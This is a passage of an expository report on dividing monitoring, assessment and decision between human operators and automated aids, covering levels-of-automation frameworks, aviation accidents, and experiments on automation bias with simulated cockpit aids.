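# Automation that watches while the operator decides: how to divide monitoring, assessment and decision

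## Watching, assessing and deciding: the stages and levels of automation

Automation, roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines it in *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of its design standard, means a machine doing on its own something that a person used to do. Some of the work that machines have taken over is physical or repetitive, such as holding an aircraft level. Some is mental, such as scanning instruments, working out what a set of readings means, or proposing a course of action. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, call the person at the controls the operator and the device an automated aid. They have long asked how to divide a job between the two. Engineers could already automate most cockpit functions when Wiener and Curry (1980) argued, in *Flight-Deck Automation*, that they now had to ask whether they should.

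The choice is hardest when the operator is accountable for the result, as pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors are.

### One patient, four aids

A doctor on night duty is looking after a patient recovering from abdominal surgery. Her only aid is the bedside sensors, and she checks their readings every so often. On one check, she sees that the patient's blood pressure has dropped and heart rate has climbed. She suspects internal bleeding, decides to give fluids and call the surgeon, and then sets up the drip herself.

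A manufacturer could sell the hospital four different aids for this job. The first sounds a tone when the blood pressure falls below a set value. The second combines the readings and displays a probable diagnosis of internal bleeding. The third also recommends fluids and a call to the surgeon. The fourth is a pump that starts the fluids.

The tone takes over some of the doctor's *monitoring*, which means watching a process or a display for events that need attention. The diagnostic display takes over *assessment*, which means working out what the observed signs mean, before anyone chooses what to do. A *decision* is that choice, here between fluids, a drug, an operation or waiting. *Decision responsibility* is the duty to judge what to do and answer for the result.

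That last definition combines judgement and accountability, but a person can have one without the other. If the doctor presses "accept" on every recommendation without looking at the patient, the hospital and the courts will still hold her to account, but she has stopped judging. Much of the argument about automated aids concerns people who remain liable for decisions they no longer judge for themselves.

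Wiener and Curry describe a takeoff at Denver that shows why it matters who decides. A Texas International DC-9 had reached about 150 knots, the speed at which the nose lifts, when the stall warning began to shake the control column. Airspeed and pitch were normal, and the warning was false. Both pilots had met false stall warnings on takeoff before, though Wiener and Curry think the crew had little choice but to treat this one as real. The pilots abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway, severely damaging the aircraft and injuring some passengers. The device had done the monitoring and had in effect supplied a wrong assessment, but the crew still made the decision, in a split second. Wiener and Curry remark that if a machine had made it, the choice between stopping and going would have belonged to a distant software designer, and they leave readers to decide whether that is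 comforting.

### The four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) turned this kind of breakdown into a general scheme for designers. It sorts the functions a machine can perform into four classes. Later writers usually call these *stages*, because the classes follow the order in which a person handles information.

- **Information acquisition** covers sensing and selecting data. A bedside monitor that records blood pressure does some of it. One that highlights unusual readings does more, and one that hides normal readings altogether does more still.
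- **Information analysis** covers drawing inferences from the data. A trend line projecting the blood pressure ten minutes ahead is a modest example, and a computed diagnosis an ambitious one.
- **Decision and action selection** covers choosing among possible responses.
- **Action implementation** covers carrying out the choice. The doctor may turn the valve herself, set a rate that a pump then maintains, or leave the whole delivery to the pump.

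Acquisition corresponds to monitoring in the doctor's work, and analysis to assessment, though the match is imperfect. A tone that sounds when pressure falls below a fixed threshold already involves a little analysis, because someone had to decide in advance which pressure is too low.

Other researchers have divided the same sequence differently. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) divides control work into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. This list has no separate stage for assessment and splits deciding into generating options and selecting one. Some evidence supports that split. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task under various divisions of labour, and performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. Treating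 deciding as a single stage may therefore be too coarse for some purposes.

The *level of automation* is how much of the work within one stage the machine does, on a continuum from none to all. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that one system can combine all four stages at different levels, and that these levels are largely independent of each other. In a hospital, for example, a machine can make the diagnosis fully automatically and the doctor can then choose the treatment unaided. Or the doctor can make the diagnosis and type it into a machine that selects and delivers the standard treatment.

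### Ten levels of deciding

The 2000 framework took its scale for the decision stage from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, above all their mechanical arms and sensors. Sheridan and Verplank did not think a fully autonomous machine was within reach for such demanding work, so they set out the arrangements between a person doing everything and a computer doing everything. The list below follows the condensed version that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues reprint from the 2000 framework in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). The right-hand column applies the scale to the patient whose blood pressure is falling.

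| Level | What the computer does | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The doctor thinks of the treatments, chooses one and gives it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A screen lists every treatment for low blood pressure |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen lists three |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen proposes fluids |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The pump starts when the doctor presses "confirm" |
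| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The pump starts after thirty seconds unless the doctor cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The pump starts and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The pump starts, and the doctor can look up what it did |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The pump starts, and a message appears only in cases that the software selects |
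| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The pump treats the patient with no provision for the doctor |

Up to level 4, the levels differ in how far the computer prepares the choice, which the person still makes and carries out. At level 5 the computer also carries out the choice, but only if the person approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. If the doctor is busy at another bed, the patient gets fluids at level 6 but not at level 5. From level 7 upward the computer acts first, and the levels mostly differ in how much the person learns about it.

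In the original report the scale took up three pages. As Johnson and colleagues describe it, one column listed what the person did and another what the computer did, with arrows between them showing which acts depended on which. The elements were requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party about it. Most reprints omit the human column and the part of the title that limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step". Sheridan later said he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

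The label "fully automatic" can be accurate for one step without describing how the whole emergency is handled, as another accident from Wiener and Curry shows. A twin-propeller Nord 262 of Swift Aire Lines had just left Los Angeles when its autofeather device acted on the right engine. Autofeather senses a loss of power during takeoff and feathers the propeller, that is, turns its blades edge-on to the wind. Its purpose is to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. The device performs that one step automatically, from sensing to execution, but the crew must still secure the dead engine, add power on the live one, adjust the controls and climb. On this flight the right engine had lost no power; a broken hydraulic hose had set off the device. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was running, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

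### Choosing a stage and a level

A designer can draw any system as a profile on four vertical scales, one for each stage, running from manual at the bottom to fully automatic at the top. The designer marks the system's level on each scale and joins the marks. The line for the bedside alarm starts high and drops to manual at the second stage. The line for the diagnostic display stays high for two stages before it drops. For a pump that detects bleeding, selects fluids and delivers them, the line stays at or near fully automatic throughout. Two products with the same label, such as "decision support", can have quite different profiles, and buyers can see the difference in the drawing before they choose one.

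Parasuraman and colleagues meant the framework as a procedure for making such choices. The designer first identifies which functions could be automated, sorts them by stage, and picks a provisional level of automation for each. The designer then works out how those levels would affect the operator's performance and raises or lowers them accordingly. These effects are the primary criteria. The secondary criteria concern the machine and the stakes, and if the design does badly on them, the designer returns to an earlier step.

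The primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill.

*Mental workload* is the effort that a job demands. Reducing it is a common reason for buying an aid, but aids do not always reduce it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer aiding because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

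*Situation awareness* is the operator's knowledge of the current state, what it means and where it is heading. A doctor who has taken a patient's readings herself all night knows that the blood pressure has been falling since two o'clock, whereas a doctor just woken by an alarm knows only that it is low.

*Complacency* means checking an automated function less often than its reliability warrants. It is sensible to check a device only rarely if it almost never fails, so a researcher who wants to show complacency needs a standard for how much checking would have been right. The related term *automation bias* means using an aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. It leads to *omission errors*, in which the operator misses an event because the aid did not signal it, and to *commission errors*, in which the operator follows a wrong directive although other available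 information contradicts it.

The remaining primary criterion is *skill decay*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It happens over months or years, so an afternoon-long trial will not detect it.

All four bear on what happens when the aid stops working. Researchers call the operator's speed and accuracy at that moment *return-to-manual performance*.

Reliability comes first among the secondary criteria, and an aid that watches for rare events can be unreliable even if its detection rate is high. Suppose the dangerous bleed occurs in one of every 1,000 patient-hours, and the alarm detects 99 per cent of bleeds but also sounds in 5 per cent of the hours without one. Over 1,000 hours, there will be about one true alarm (1 × 0.99) and about fifty false ones (999 × 0.05). When the alarm sounds, the chance that the patient is bleeding is 0.99 ÷ 50.94, or roughly 2 per cent. These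 figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event, which is why the FAA chapter advises designers to warn users that false alarms are inevitable. Frequent false alarms lead people to ignore the device or switch it off.

The designer also has to weigh the harm that a wrong decision or action would do. The expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity, so an aid that rarely errs can still be a bad choice if its errors kill. Severity depends partly on which stage is automated. A wrong tone loses the doctor a minute, but an error by the pump is more serious because the patient has already received a treatment. The designer should also consider how easily the aid integrates with the rest of the equipment.

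Parasuraman and colleagues present all this as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. It is objective in that experimenters can measure most of the criteria, but they still have to decide how to weigh one criterion against another. If a diagnostic display cuts a doctor's workload by a third but makes her slower to notice when the display is wrong, someone has to judge whether the ward is better off.

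### Degree of automation

To compare aids from different workplaces, researchers need a way of saying that one involves more automation than another. *Degree of automation* serves this purpose. It is a rank ordering that combines stage and level, and it rests on three postulates, each with the proviso that everything else is equal:

- a higher level within a stage is more automation;
- a later stage is more automation;
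- in consequence, higher levels across a greater number of stages are also more automation.

Suppose each aid scores 0 for manual work, 1 for a low level of automation or 2 for a high level at each of four stages: acquisition, analysis, selection and implementation. The alarm is then (2, 0, 0, 0), the diagnostic display (2, 2, 0, 0), the recommending aid (2, 2, 1, 0) and the self-acting pump (2, 2, 2, 2). Each aid matches or exceeds the one before it at every stage, so they are clearly ranked from least to most automated. Many real aids can be ranked this way, because a device that recommends a treatment has usually gathered and analysed the data already.

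Other pairs can be ranked only by the second postulate, the convention that later stages count for more. For example, the alarm is (2, 0, 0, 0), while a program that has no sensors but gives a diagnosis from readings the doctor takes and types in is (0, 2, 0, 0). The program counts as more automation only by this convention, which is reasonable because later stages are closer to the act.

There are also pairs that the ordering cannot rank. One monitor takes over acquisition completely and shows the doctor only the readings it classes as abnormal (2, 0, 0, 0). A rival product leaves the watching and the diagnosis to her, then lists some possible treatments (0, 0, 1, 0). The monitor has a higher level of automation, but the treatment list automates a later stage. The figures only indicate order, so adding them up to put the monitor ahead by two to one would assume that a step up in acquisition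 is the same size as a step up in selection. No one has a scale to establish that.

This gap matters because the pair that cannot be ranked is close to one a buyer may care about, an aid that watches a great deal and an aid that advises a little. The watching aid may not be the smaller intrusion on the doctor's judgement that it seems, because a monitor that hides "normal" readings settles part of the diagnosis before the doctor begins. Johnson and colleagues, who have wider objections to levels, argue that if one party filters the options and the other cannot know what was removed, it is not obvious which of them holds the power.

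The ordering has limits, but it lets researchers state a general hypothesis called the *lumberjack effect*. More automation helps more in routine work but does more harm when the automation fails, just as a taller tree falls further. Some researchers have proposed that the harm begins mainly when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action.

### The work that automation leaves behind

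The framework of 2000 gives designers a way to decide what the machine should do. In 1983, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had started with what remains for the person. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove him. The operator is left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, which can be an arbitrary collection for which nobody has planned any support.

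The operator usually still has two duties: to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone who can. Bainbridge argues that automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

Taking over requires manual skill. When an experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting, he makes few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. A novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade with disuse, especially the fine control of timing and strength of response. A once-experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may therefore be a novice again when he needs to act. He will also find the instruments harder to interpret, because he cannot tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Since something is already wrong when he takes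 over, he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but he has less skill and a heavier workload.

Taking over also requires two kinds of knowledge, according to Bainbridge. The first is a general understanding of the process, which people develop through use and feedback and recall more easily the more often they use it. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace it. She reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The second is a current picture of what the process is doing, including predictions and partly made decisions. This takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. When an alarm calls an operator in from other work, he does not have that time and must act on minimal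 information or wait until he has had time to think.

Bainbridge cites wartime and post-war vigilance research, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A person therefore cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not ensure attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

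Bainbridge's most serious objection is that no one can verify in real time that a computer is making decisions correctly. It can apply fully specified rules faster than a person, to more variables and with more exact criteria, so the operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear why the operator's sense of what is acceptable should prevail. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has an impossible task. As a partial solution, she suggests that the computer could decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even where these are technically second best.

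She summarizes the problem as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone in continuous control of the process could perform. The systems that work best need human intervention least often, so they may require the most spending on training, which contradicts the usual business case for automation.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it does not measure how large any of these effects are. It is mainly about machines that control a process from minute to minute, so it is less clear how far it applies to an aid that only watches. A doctor with a bedside alarm still makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, and so stays in practice at both. But the doctor no longer looks at the readings regularly, and may lose some of the up-to-date understanding that Bainbridge thought good decisions depend on.

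### Who is monitoring whom

This report has so far used "monitoring" in more than one sense. Discussions of automation often fail to distinguish these senses, which causes much confusion because monitoring can improve in one sense while getting worse in another.

**The aid monitors the world.** The bedside alarm does this, and so does the ground proximity warning system that American airliners began to carry in the mid-1970s, which sounds when an aircraft is closing on terrain. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a set of guidelines for NASA, notes that accidents in which crews flew working aircraft into the ground fell sharply after the system was introduced. He also notes that the system only advised, and the pilot had to make the escape manoeuvre.

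**The operator monitors the aid.** Bainbridge thought people could not sustain this duty. Wiener and Curry recount how the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011, coming in to land at Miami on a clear night in late 1972, noticed that a landing-gear light had failed to come on. They put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet and became absorbed in the bulb. The autopilot disengaged without anyone noticing, and the aircraft descended in a slow spiral into the ground. The cockpit voice recorder picked up an altitude alert during the descent, but the crew did not react. The FAA chapter requires designers to let users monitor their automation, suggests access to the raw data as one way to do it, and advises against more than twenty minutes of continuous pure monitoring.

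**The aid monitors the operator.** Airliners carry alarms that sound if the crew begins a takeoff with the flaps in the wrong position. One of Billings's first principles is that people and machines both fail unpredictably, so each should check the other. The machine can check the person only if it has some information about what the person is trying to do. Wiener and Curry describe a crew who entered a northern latitude for their starting position when they were in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the navigation system caught the mistake before takeoff, and the crew had to turn back. A *critiquing aid* extends this kind of checking from slips to judgements. It lets the operator form a view first, then points out possible errors in it.

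A device can move from one of these roles to another without any change to its design. Altitude alerts and takeoff-configuration warnings began as a second line of defence, meant to catch steps a pilot had missed. Billings reports that after long periods of dependable service they became the primary alert in practice, as pilots began to wait for the warning instead of checking for themselves. He cites two accidents, a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, in which the crews apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration before takeoff as their procedures required, and the warning system failed to sound. The manufacturer had supplied the system to monitor the operator, but the crews seem to have relied on it to monitor the aircraft, without anyone monitoring the system itself.

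So an operator who hands over monitoring may take on a new and worse monitoring task, which is to look out for the rare failure of a device that nearly always works. We cannot tell from the framework alone whether an aid can monitor the world without also taking over the operator's judgement. The ground proximity warning is good evidence that it can, because crews kept the decision and fewer of them died. Crews could still decide badly, however. In another case from Wiener and Curry, a captain continued an approach through three such warnings, crossed the runway threshold 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end.

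Automated monitoring could nevertheless move part of the judgement to the machine in four ways, without changing the person's formal authority. Someone chooses the alarm threshold in advance, a filter hides some readings, the operator no longer builds a running picture of the situation, and the operator gets into the habit of waiting for the alarm. Experiments to find the size of these effects have to measure at least three things: how accurate the person and the aid are together while the aid works, how the person copes when it fails or is wrong, and how much unaided skill remains after long use.

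## A monitoring aid in a simulated cockpit

People miss events even without an automated aid, so to show that an aid causes omission errors, an experimenter must measure how often people miss the same events without one. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, made this comparison with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in the late 1990s. She describes it in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, her final report to NASA on five related studies, and the three published a journal version in 1999.

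### The task and the aid

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight short simulated flights on a desktop program that imitates the tracking and monitoring work of airline pilots. The screen was divided into quarters. In one, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol aligned with a moving circle. This task was continuous and took the most attention. In another, the aircraft moved slowly across a map, and each time it touched a red or blue triangle (a waypoint), the student had to press the button of the same colour, as if reporting a position by radio. A third quarter held the gauges. When one gauge entered its red zone, the student had to press the button for that gauge. When three did so at once, the student had to press a reset button instead. If the student didn't respond within ten seconds, the gauge returned to normal and the event counted as missed.

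The last quarter was for messages from the aid, which only half of the students had. The experimenters called it an Automated Monitoring Aid, but it also recommended a specific response to each event it announced, which is level 4 on the ten-level scale of deciding.

There were 100 events in about 67 minutes, or one every 40 seconds. The aid handled 88 of them correctly. It gave no message for six, each an opportunity for an omission error. It gave a wrong directive for another six, such as reporting that a gauge was in the red when it was not, and each of these was an opportunity for a commission error. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways. They also said that the gauges and the map were always accurate, and every student with the aid remembered this afterwards.

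That instruction makes the results easier to interpret than most evidence on complacency. Whenever the aid and the instruments disagreed, the instruments were right, and the student could see them on the same screen. Real pilots lack that assurance because their instruments can also fail.

### What the aid gained and what it lost

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six. Even so, the aided group did better overall, getting an average of 88.67 of the 100 events right, against 83.68 for the unaided group.

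The NASA report's discussion wrongly gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 per cent. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, so their accuracy was 59 per cent. The 65 per cent is probably a slip, because it matches the rate at which students followed wrong directives (3.92 out of six). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a news article about the journal version, agrees with the means. It reports that students erred on 65 per cent of the false prompts and missed 41 per cent of the unprompted events, compared with 3 per cent without the aid.

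The overall totals are consistent with the separate results only if the unaided students' total counts all six wrong-directive events as correct, presumably because these students received no directives and so could not follow a wrong one.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
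| Aid's directive wrong | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 (inferred) | −3.92 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

So the aid gained about 11.2 events when it was right and lost about 6.2 when it was silent or wrong. If every event matters equally, students were better off with it. They were worse off if a lost event matters more than about 1.8 times as much as a gained one (11.18 ÷ 6.18). That threshold may be slightly low, since an unaided student could presumably have mishandled some of the six events counted as automatically correct. If only the losses from silence are counted, the threshold rises to about five times.

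The threshold also depends on how often the aid fails. This aid failed on 12 events in 100, far more than an airline would accept. If it failed on only one in 100 and the students behaved as before, it would gain about 12.6 events for every half an event lost, and the lost events would have to be about 24 times as serious to cancel out the gain. If people stopped checking a more reliable aid altogether, the threshold would fall to about 13. Overlooking an engine fire could easily be more than 13 times as bad as reporting a waypoint late, so we can't decide whether a cockpit should have such an aid just by counting correct responses.

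Skitka remarks that the aided students performed almost exactly at the level of the aid, which was right 88 per cent of the time. They did not always follow it, however. If they had, they would have got all 88 of the events on which the aid was right and none of the other 12. They got about five of the 88 wrong and between five and six of the 12 right, so the two differences nearly cancelled out.

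It is less clear which of the aid's two functions produced the benefit. For the six silent events, the experimenters counted a miss only if the student pressed nothing, whereas for the 88 ordinary events they counted correct responses. Unaided students responded to 97 per cent of the silent events and responded correctly to 82 per cent of the ordinary ones. If they overlooked ordinary events as rarely as silent ones, they failed to notice fewer than three of the 88 and responded wrongly to more than 13. On that reading, most of the gain came from the aid's advice about which button to press rather than from its monitoring. This is only an inference, because the report does not break the errors down in this way and the two sets had a somewhat different mix of events. It matters because delegating the monitoring led to the omission errors, and the students may have hardly needed help with monitoring.

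The aided students showed no other measurable gains. They tracked the moving circle no better than the others, rated the session as equally difficult and reported equal effort.

### Handing over responsibility

After the last flight, the students with the aid filled in a questionnaire. They answered two items on whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the waypoints, and two on whether it had helped them respond more accurately. They also estimated how often it had failed. Skitka correlated the answers with the errors of 39 students. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

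| What the student reported | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid took responsibility for the tasks | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The aid made responses more accurate | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Share of events that the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Share of directives that were wrong | −0.35 | −0.44 |

The figures on responsibility fit a pattern known from social psychology. People tend to make less effort in a group than alone (*social loafing*), and they feel less obliged to act when others share a duty (*diffusion of responsibility*). In one experiment that Skitka cites, people made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen when they worked in groups of three as when they worked alone. She suggests that people treat a computer as another member of the team. In her interview with Aviation Today, she adds that a general preference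 for mental shortcuts and a readiness to defer to the computer as an authority may also play a part.

Students who thought that the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds. These correlations are nearly as strong as those for responsibility, and with 39 people, the gap between 0.66 and 0.59 is too small to be meaningful. This is evidence against the idea that the operator's attitude makes the difference, so that an aid does harm when operators give it the job of monitoring but is safe when they treat it as a help in making their own accurate assessment.

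The belief in accuracy was also largely correct. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students did much better with it than without it. A student who relied on it heavily would have had more correct responses to credit to the aid, and also more omissions and commissions. Because the questionnaire came at the end, the beliefs may have resulted from how students used the aid rather than influenced it. Many students probably held both beliefs, and the report does not separate their effects.

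The comparison between the groups is much stronger evidence than the correlations. Both groups faced the same events, but the group with an aid announcing them noticed far fewer when the aid was silent. This is good evidence that operators monitor less when an aid monitors for them. The experiment provides no such comparison for an aid that supports assessment, because every aided student had the same aid. There was also very little to assess, since a pointer in a red zone called for a particular button. The student did not have to work out what had gone wrong or choose between plausible responses, as the doctor with a bleeding patient does.

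Students who thought the aid had given wrong directives more often followed fewer of the wrong ones, but this distrust protected them only modestly. (The report's text reverses this relationship, but the signs in its table are clear.) On average, the students underestimated the aid. They estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its directives were right, when the true figure for each was 94 per cent. They still followed most of the wrong directives, even though they knew the gauges were always right.

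### Why people follow a wrong directive

A student who pressed the wrong button because the aid advised it may never have looked at the gauges, or may have seen that they contradicted the aid and believed the aid anyway. A better display could help in the first case by drawing attention to the gauges, but it would not help a student who sees them and disregards them.

Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with three written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined piloting a twin-engined aircraft after a loud bang and a smell of smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which differed in the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges and in whether the nearest airport was close or far away. A choice that followed the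 computer scored +1, and one that followed the gauges scored −1. The average was 0.01, so the group as a whole had no preference for the computer. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

Skitka concludes that people do not discount the gauges once they have seen the conflict, and that commission errors happen because they fail to look. The evidence only partly supports this. The scenarios showed the conflict to students who had no joystick to operate and no other task, and told them the odds. The averages also hide a split in the aircraft scenario, where one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which reports later work with fault-diagnosis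 aids, suggests that incomplete checking, discounting, and looking at information without taking it in can all lead to commission errors.

The difference also affects how much an operator is to blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) defines *weak* automation bias as following an aid without consulting evidence within easy reach, and *strong* automation bias as following it despite knowing of contrary evidence. The paper links the weak form with negligence. If Skitka is right, most of her students' commission errors were weak automation bias.

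In the scenarios, students also preferred doing something to doing nothing. In the reactor scenario, one source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed and the other that all was well. Students leaned towards the computer when it indicated a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and towards the gauges when they did (−0.38). The preference was stronger when wrongly failing to act could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students tended to pull over in a safe neighbourhood, even if the less reliable source reported the fault, but not in a dangerous one.

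In the simulated cockpit, the aid wrongly directed students to press a button when the gauges generally called for no action or a different one. Some of the 3.92 commission errors may therefore reflect a readiness to act on any alarm, whether or not it comes from a computer.

### A second person, an order to verify, and training

Airliners have two pilots, which should help if the problem is that one person stops looking. For her next study, Skitka recruited 144 students, who worked as 48 crews of two and 48 solo pilots. All of them had the aid, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. The pilot tracked the target and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the display, but also had multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

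Participants received one of three kinds of training. The experimenters told one group that they *could* check the aid's directives against the instruments, and told a second group that they *must*. The third group received the same instruction as the second and also learned about omission and commission errors, including why people make them and how to prevent them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive.

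On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Neither the second person nor the prompt made a significant difference to either number. Explaining the errors to participants reduced commission errors reliably, but ordering them to verify did not. Participants trained with the explanation followed 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those ordered to verify and 3.84 for those given the ordinary instructions. None of the measures reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the journal version.

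An average of 1.85 misses in six is a rate of 31 per cent. If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. The crews missed far more than that, so either the co-pilots hardly watched or both people tended to rely on the aid at the same moments. However, the participants were students with no training in working as a crew, and the co-pilots had sums to do. Skitka mentions a parallel study at NASA in which two-pilot crews also made these errors, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

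The training probably helped with commission errors but not omission errors because an operator who has learned to distrust directives can check the gauge whenever a directive appears. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts the operator to check. To catch the event, the operator must scan the gauges constantly, which is the work that the aid took over. Even the gain on commission errors was limited, as the trained participants still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives.

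### Pilots and accountability

Students working for course credit have little at stake, so professionals might be more careful. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters reminded them that they could check for an engine fire in five ways besides the computer's warning message. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a later questionnaire, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

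Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested whether accountability would make pilots check the automation more. The pilots flew "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect on performance. When the researchers reexamined the data, however, they found that pilots who *felt* accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

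Airlines and hospitals may therefore not get operators to judge more carefully by stating in their procedures that the operator remains responsible. The finding about felt accountability is more hopeful, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not plan that comparison in advance or control which pilots felt accountable. Being careful may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might have no effect.

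Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot may sincerely report confirming a fire from other signs when there were none. Investigators and managers therefore cannot learn how well operators check an aid just by asking them.

### An aid that always performs the same

Some years before these studies, Raja Parasuraman, later the first author of the stages-and-levels framework, examined how an aid's record affects the attention people give it. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults tracked a target and managed an aircraft's fuel by hand while a computer monitored four meters. When a pointer drifted off centre, the computer normally lit a red warning and corrected the fault within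 four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

There were 16 faults in every ten minutes. For one group, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of the group and nine for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. The groups had similarly high detection rates when they monitored by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes with the computer. In every later period, the group with changing reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the computer missed. Its detection rate passed 80 per cent after 40 minutes, while the constant group's stayed low.

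Within the constant group, whether the computer missed two or seven faults in every 16 made no significant difference. This surprised the researchers, since people would be expected to watch a machine more closely if it missed nearly half the faults. Their explanation is that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and revise it only if the device's behaviour changes. But with so few participants, the study could have missed a real difference. The instructions may also have encouraged participants to neglect the monitoring, because they were told to concentrate on the tracking and the fuel, though also to catch any faults the computer missed. Both groups had the same instructions, however, so these cannot explain the difference between the groups.

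For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's monitoring to test how participants performed when they returned to manual monitoring. The constant group began to catch more faults but never matched the other group. Planned handovers seem to do less harm. In a separate experiment in the same report, a computer took over one of three tasks for ten minutes, and participants did about as well after it returned the task as they had before. However, they took the task back at the start of a new period, not in the middle of a fault.

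*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports both the effect of constant reliability and a second experiment, in which participants had nothing to do except monitor. They detected the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. People can evidently supervise an aid of this kind for the length of a session if they give it their full attention. But operators usually get a monitoring aid because they have other work to do, and the participants who stopped checking were those who had other work.

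## Aids that report a condition and aids that recommend an action

The monitoring aid in Skitka's cockpit experiment reported an event and named the button to press in the same message. Her students followed most of its wrong directives, but the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better if the aid had only reported the event. Testing this requires keeping the task the same and changing only what the aid displays. On the hospital ward, one version of the screen would read "probable internal bleeding" and the other "give fluids and call the surgeon". Researchers call the first a *status display* and the second a *command display*. A status display automates the analysis of information, while a command display also automates the selection of an action.

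### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, can cause either to stall (lose lift). The pilot needs to know which one has stalled because the standard recoveries are nearly opposite. After a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. After a tailplane stall, the pilot pulls back on the controls and retracts the flaps.

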